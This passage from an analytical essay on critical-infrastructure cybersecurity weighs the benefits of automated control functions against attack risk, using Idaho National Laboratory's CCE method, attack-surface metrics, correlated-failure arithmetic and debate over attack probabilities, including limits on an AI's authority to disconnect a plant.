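Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. If an AI reports 200 flaws and a plant's only technician can repair and test two a week, the work will take almost two years. She would do better to disconnect some of the equipment from outside networks, since a single visit can make many of the flaws unreachable from outside. *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that no hospital or water utility signed an open letter on using AI for defence.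 Wolfgang Goerlich, an IANS adviser, says that access to AI models won't be enough to fix short-staffed teams and old, unpatched systems. The firm's first recommendations are to take SCADA systems off public networks and to divide networks properly.

Responding to an attack in progress is harder without giving the AI some authority. An operator may not notice an intruder within 16 minutes, let alone stop one. Dubber and Lazar want AI that detects unusual behaviour in control networks as it happens. An AI outside the plant could do this with readings sent through a data diode, but it could only raise an alarm.

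If the plant keeps a two-way connection, the owner could also let the AI cut it. This gives the AI much less power than letting it run the pumps, provided that the local controllers keep working when the link is down. If the AI cut the link by mistake twice a month and somebody took an hour each time to check and reconnect it, the operators would lose remote control for 24 hours a year. An attacker could also learn to trigger the cut, perhaps on the night of a storm, and leave fifty sewage pumps unsupervised. The pumps would keep running, but a crew would have to find any that had failed. The switch should therefore let the AI disconnect the plant but allow only a person on site to reconnect it.

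## Deciding whether an automated function is worth its risk

Owners have to weigh how useful each automated function is on ordinary days against the harm it could cause if an intruder misused it or it failed. Letting an AI disconnect a plant but not reconnect it is a small example of this choice. A simple calculation can compare the benefit with the risk, but it goes wrong when one attack reaches many sites at once, and it requires the probability of an attack, which nobody knows well.

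### The cases side by side

In the table, "reach" means how much somebody in control of the function could affect from one place.

| Function | Main benefit | Authority | Reach | Safe state? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled breakers in Ukraine | Faster switching without a crew | Cut and restore power | Dozens of substations | No | Crews close breakers by hand |
| Digital shutdown systems | Easier testing, fewer false trips | Stop the plant, or fail to | One plant | Often, but a reactor still needs cooling | A separate hard-wired trip, if the owner kept one |
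| Switch in a smart meter | Cheaper debt collection | Disconnect a home | Millions of homes, unless a quota applies | No | Electricians visit each house |
| Automatic rerouting of power | About half the lost supply saved | Switch lines on and off | From one line to hundreds | No | Crews work the switches by hand |
| Manufacturer's link to solar inverters | Diagnosis and security updates | Change output and software | Much of a continent's solar power | For one roof, but not for the grid | Reserve power stations |
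| Positive train control | Fewer collisions and derailments | Stop trains | All of a railway's equipped trains | Usually | Drivers and signals, at low speed |
| Networked water and sewage pumps | Fewer site visits | Run and stop pumps | 16 sites in Plymouth | No, though a full tower gives time | Staff run pumps by hand |
| AI control of a tank with a separate level switch | Lower energy costs | Move valves until the switch trips | One tank, or every plant with the same model | Only for a while | An ordinary controller or manual operation |

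The meter switch has the weakest case, because it mainly saves suppliers money and could cut off more homes than electricians can visit in a month. Positive train control has one of the strongest, because it saves lives and an intruder who captures it can do little except stop trains. A shutdown system has the smallest reach of the equipment that attackers have captured, but disabling it could lead to an explosion, so reach alone isn't enough to judge the risk.

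Reach also depends on how the owner sets up the function, as with Gulf Power's small groups of line switches. An owner therefore has to fill in the table for the equipment as installed.

### Starting from the worst outcome

A large utility has thousands of functions and can't study them all closely. Idaho National Laboratory's method for choosing which to study is consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells engineers to assume that the attacker is already inside, has every password, understands the equipment and has plenty of money. The engineers then rank possible attacks by the damage they would do, largely ignoring how likely they are.

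Idaho National Laboratory's training example, *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), concerns an imaginary country that wants to sell electricity to the rest of Europe. The utility has just installed computers in the three substations that connect to the European market. These computers manage the batteries that power the breakers, relays and communications. If the batteries run down, nobody can control the substation remotely. A repair crew needs at least three hours to arrive, and recharging the batteries can take a day.

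In phase 1, the team decides that losing one of these substations for six hours would be intolerable. It then scores four possible attacks from 1 to 5 on how widely they spread, how long the outage lasts and how hard it would be to trust the equipment afterwards. It triples the duration score and doubles the trust score.

| Attack | Spread (×1) | Duration (×3) | Trust (×2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
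| Open the breakers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cut communications, so that a crew has to visit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Open the breakers and disable the control room | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Run down the batteries unnoticed, then open the breakers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

The weights do not affect this ranking, because each attack scores at least as high as the one above it in every column. Real cases may not follow this pattern. An attack that spreads widely but ends within two hours would score 5, 1 and 1, for a weighted total of 10, while a long outage at one site would score 1, 5 and 1, for a total of 18. If the team had tripled the score for spread instead of duration, the totals would be reversed. A team should therefore try other weights before it relies on the ranking.

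In phase 2, the team maps everything the worst attack would involve. For the batteries, this includes wiring diagrams, manuals, network connections, suppliers and the people who maintain them. It also records where each document is stored and who can read it. In phase 3, people with experience of attacking systems use the map to work out how an intruder could reach the batteries and what the intruder would need to know.

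In phase 4, the team removes those routes or limits the damage. Idaho National Laboratory recommends taking the battery controller off the network, sending its alarms over separate wires, and having an operator check the voltage on site, perhaps every hour. It also suggests moving one of the charger's two power supplies to a point that the substation's own switches can't disconnect. The utility keeps automatic charging and loses only the ability to change the settings remotely.

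The hourly checks could cost more than the wiring. If nobody works at the three substations now, staffing them around the clock would take 12 to 15 people, four or five for each post. Even then, someone with a laptop at the substation could change the controller's settings. The laboratory concedes that it probably can't rule out the attack without replacing the automated controllers with electromechanical devices.

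*Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on the laboratory's approach, ranks the remedies. The best is to leave out the dangerous capability. The second is to replace it with a less dangerous one, and the third is to put a physical barrier around it. Rules for staff come fourth. Passwords, patches and other security software come last, much as removing a hazard from a factory is better than giving the workers helmets.

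### Whether the method works

The evidence for CCE comes mostly from the people who run it. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), written for the laboratory, reports that CCE's first trial, at the utility Florida Power and Light, succeeded and changed how the company operated its digital systems. The laboratory has since run more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and military bases, and the programme has received over $40 million in federal funding since 2018. At a large gas company, the team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the danger to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

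That result is useful if the team chose the right stations, but nobody outside can check. Idaho National Laboratory's brochure *Consequence driven Cyber Informed Engineering* (2021) cites as its evidence from a utility pilot that the utility's engineers said the process had changed their perspective. Andrew Bochman told CyberWire in *A new approach to mission critical systems* (2018) that changing people's minds was the real aim. He estimated that a third of the reaction from other specialists was confused or negative. In a stronger test, an independent team would attack a copy of the system before and after the changes and measure how much supply it could cut off and for how long.

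Dale Peterson, a control-system security consultant, likes much of the method but thinks its promoters contradict themselves. Their slogan is that anybody who is targeted will be compromised. Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, argues that if this is literally true, there is no point in buying another security control to make a break-in less likely, yet phase 4 includes many such controls. The Baltavia example supports his point, since it includes firewalls, stronger logins and malware scanners as well as the physical changes.

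Peterson thinks defences can make a successful attack unlikely but never impossible. He would start with some basic security and then usually work on limiting the damage. He notes that a CCE project takes six to twelve months, which is far more than a town with two public works employees could manage. His shorter version, which Braham could do in an afternoon, is to list the worst events an attack could cause and find a way to make each less harmful.

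Neither version measures a function's value. The Baltavian utility can use CCE to find which function to examine first, but it still has to decide whether remote access to the batteries saves enough trouble to justify keeping it.

### What attack-surface metrics count

Engineers also try to measure risk by counting the ways into a system. Early metrics counted open network connections, running services and user accounts. Later ones gave more weight to entry points that offered an attacker more power for less effort. Tamimi and Lee (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that physical systems such as power grids also need a measure of physical harm. They multiply each connection's exposure by the impact of false data sent over it, such as the megawatts of supply customers would lose. They do the same for the software at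 the receiving end and add up the results.

Their formula for a connection's exposure is

exposure = 1 / (1 + *t*),

where *t* is a score for its protections. An unprotected radio link scores 0, so its exposure is 1. A wired link with the strongest encryption and related protections on their scale scores 10, which gives an exposure of 1/11, or about 0.09.

Suppose the town with fifty sewage pumps replaces its fifty modems, each controlling one pump, with a single gateway that controls them all. The number of outside connections falls by 98%, but if the gateway is no better protected than a modem, the total weighted by impact stays the same, because one connection that affects fifty pumps counts as much as fifty connections that affect one pump each. The weighted total is a better measure than a simple count, but it still doesn't reflect that an intruder who gets through one entry point can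 now stop every pump instead of one.

The gateway may still be the right choice, because a town can protect one device more carefully than fifty. With the strongest protections, the total for the connections would fall from 50 to about 4.5. But that drop depends on the scale, which lowers the score for encrypted connections and doesn't include the risk of stolen passwords like those the attackers used in Ukraine. Engineers can use such metrics to compare two designs for the same system, but not to find out how likely an attack is.

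### The basic test

The usual economic test is to add a function if

*B* > *C* + *p* × *L*,

where *B* is its yearly benefit, *C* its yearly running cost, *p* the probability that somebody abuses it in a given year and *L* the resulting loss. An owner who doesn't know *p* can turn the test around and calculate the probability at which the function stops being worthwhile:

*p* = (*B* − *C*) / *L*.

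Chattanooga's automated power lines save customers an estimated $21.2 million a year more than they cost. If an attack through those lines cost the city $200 million, the automation would be worthwhile unless the chance of such an attack exceeded 10.6% a year. If the attack cost $2 billion, the limit would be about 1%. The utility only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the limit, not estimate it exactly.

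The probability should cover only the risk the function adds. If an intruder could black out the same streets through equipment the utility must keep anyway, removing the automation would lose all of its benefit and prevent little harm.

Besides comparing a function with doing without it, owners should compare it with a more limited version. Suppose a meter switch saves a supplier £20 million a year and costs £2 million a year, and an attack on all its customers would cost £3 billion. The switch is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an attack is below 0.6%. If adding a fortnight's delay reduces the saving to £19 million but lets the supplier stop most attacks in time, cutting the loss to £30 million, the switch is worthwhile at any yearly chance below 57%. These figures are invented, but they show that giving up a little of the benefit can matter more than estimating the probability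 better.

A supplier may still choose the version without the delay, because it keeps the £20 million while its customers bear most of the £3 billion loss. If the supplier counts only its own losses, the switch passes the test at almost any probability. A regulator has to count everyone's losses or make the supplier liable for them.

### A thousand sites

The test is most misleading when an owner works out the risk at one site and multiplies it by the number of sites. The following example is constructed. A company has 1,000 sites, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average,

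1,000 × 0.01 = 10

sites go down each year. This average is the same whether intruders attack the sites independently or one attack takes down all 1,000 together once in a hundred years.

If each lost site did the same harm, the two situations would also have the same expected harm. But crews and spare parts run out. Suppose one crew repairs one site a day. With *N* sites down, the last one waits *N* days, and the total for all of them is

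*N* × (*N* + 1) / 2

days out of service. Ten sites lose 55 days between them, while 1,000 sites lose 500,500, and the last has to wait almost three years. Freeman and colleagues warn of this situation at a utility that uses one model of controller everywhere. They write that repairs after an attack on all of them might be impossible "from a workforce perspective".

For large numbers, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of sites down. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the harm be exactly *N*² units. If the sites fail independently, the average of *N*² is the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the number changes from year to year:

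10² + 9.9 = 109.9.

If they all fail together, it is

0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000.

The expected harm is therefore about ninety times as great, although the average number of sites down is the same. The table also includes two intermediate cases.

| How the sites fail | Average number down | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | About 110 |
| 5% of each site's risk comes from an attack on all of them | 10 | About 600 |
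| In 20 separate groups of 50 | 10 | About 600 |
| All together | 10 | 10,000 |

A small shared risk accounts for most of the expected harm, as it did with the two shutdown channels. But a company whose sites would all fail together can remove 94% of the expected harm by dividing them into twenty really separate groups, without making any single site safer.

The company's own records, however, would make the connected system look safer. If the sites fail independently, some will almost certainly fail every year, which will keep the company's crews busy and well practised. If the sites can only fail together, the company has an 82% chance of going twenty years without a failure. Its managers may trust that record and let the crews go.

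The formula still works if *L* is the loss from the whole attack, including the added loss while failed systems wait for repairs. Multiplying the loss from a single failure by 1,000 leaves out that added loss, because it treats the failures as if they happened on different days.

### How little anyone knows about the probability

Attacks with physical effects are rare. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Even if all 57 had hit American water systems, the chance of an attack on any one system would have been below 0.04% that year. But in July 2026 alone, attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems. Although not all of those attacks affected the water, they show how much one campaign can change a yearly figure.

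The count is probably also too low, since owners sometimes fail to recognise an attack, as happened at the Saudi petrochemical plant and the Polish heat and power plant. An average over all sites is little use to an individual owner, because a controller on the open internet with no password is at much higher risk than one behind a data diode.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If a country has gone 25 years without a cyberattack that caused a weeks-long blackout, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 11%. Assuming the risk stayed constant, a country with that risk would have about a one in twenty chance of 25 clean years. Engineers can test a thousand valves to learn how often they stick, but they have no similar way to measure how often foreign governments will attack.

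The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko thinks the danger from cyberattacks is overrated. In his 2019 essay "Cybersecurity is not very important", he pointed out that the world was doing well and that none of the giant digital disasters people had warned of had happened. He told Communications of the ACM that experts have known for decades how to prevent most damaging attacks, but organisations didn't bother because security "has simply not been very important" to them. He thinks ordinary businesses should concentrate on ordinary crime, keep good backups, and leave hostile states to armies and intelligence agencies, just as nobody expected most households to build a fallout shelter.

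Odlyzko says there will surely be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", but he groups it with earthquakes, solar storms and pandemics, and wants governments to prepare to recover from all of them. Much of this is sensible for a small town. Braham can't defeat a foreign intelligence service, but its tower, its backup and two people who know the plant are useful after a storm as well as an attack. However, an attacker, unlike a storm, can alter a controller's program while the screens look normal, and can return after crews have finished repairs.

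His evidence from businesses' choices is weaker, because it shows only that better security wasn't worth the money to the businesses, which don't pay for all the harm an attack does to other people. He also acknowledges that some companies had underestimated the risk before thieves took their customers' data.

Odlyzko argues that messy software sometimes protects its owner, which is awkward for advocates of simplicity. Attackers seldom get through it without leaving traces, and their malware often goes wrong, as Triton did. But this protection depends on complicated systems being hard for attackers to understand, and AI models are making such systems easier to understand.

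In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) agreed that things had gone well so far, but worried that this would change as computers gained more control over physical things, because security failures would then threaten lives as well as data. The past record covers years when fewer machines could act on their own and attackers needed more skill. In the TechTarget article, Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner fears that AI will let almost any determined group learn how a plant's controls work. Dragos reports that several groups are already studying such controls inside the networks they have entered.

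The record also comes mostly from peacetime. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, says that criminals avoid hurting people because it is bad for business, and that governments probably hold back for fear of retaliation. Neither restraint is reliable in a war. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of going to war with a capable enemy, which would then have a 50% chance of attacking its grid. The chance of an attack would average 1% a year. A record of thirty peaceful years would contain no attacks, even though the chance of one in the first year of a war would be 50%.

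These replies give good reasons to distrust the historical figures, but they don't supply better figures. An owner who needs a probability can try a wide range, say from 0.1% to 10%, and see whether the decision changes. The uncertainty matters only if it does, and in that case the owner would do better to reduce the possible loss than to commission another forecast.

### When an event is unacceptable

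An average can also hide a difference that most people would care about. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried out a method for rare but severe grid failures, and expressed the risk as the energy that customers would go without in an average year. By this measure, a city that uses 1,000 megawatts loses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year whether it has a one-hour blackout every year or a 100-hour blackout once a century. An hour without power is a nuisance, but after four days a water tower like Braham's would be empty unless the utility had a generator to refill it, and people who depend on medical equipment at home might have died.

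Some of this difference disappears if the owner adds up deaths and damage instead of megawatt-hours. But an average still assumes that good years can offset bad ones. This is reasonable for false stops on a railway, which happen often and which the railway survives, but not for a failure that bankrupts a company or kills someone. Bochman reserves CCE for the few functions whose loss for more than a day or two would put an organisation out of business.

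Calling such an event unacceptable means deciding that no ordinary saving justifies the risk, even if the event is very unlikely. Peterson takes this position, which usefully avoids the need to know the exact probability. But the decision is a judgement about what people are willing to risk, which engineers can't calculate. Freeman and colleagues leave that judgement to the organisation's decision-makers, who might set the limit at an outage that costs a million dollars to repair. For a water utility, the residents and the hospital should also have a say, because they would live through the outage.

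A rule based only on worst cases can forbid almost any function, because someone can imagine a disaster for nearly every one. Leaving a function out also has a worst case, so the owner has to compare the two. A railway without positive train control risks another collision like the one at Chatsworth, and a town without remote alarms risks a pump failing just after the daily visit.

A practical approach is to set a limit on the worst case first, then use the average case to choose among the designs that meet it. Suppose the town with fifty sewage pumps has a crew of four who can keep up with six wells in heavy rain. The town could require that no single login or command can stop more than six pumps, which means dividing them into at least nine groups. It can then use the benefit test to decide whether remote control is worth the price of nine separate systems. If all nine use the same model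 of controller, one flaw could still let an intruder into every group, so the town should also keep its float switches as an independent backup.
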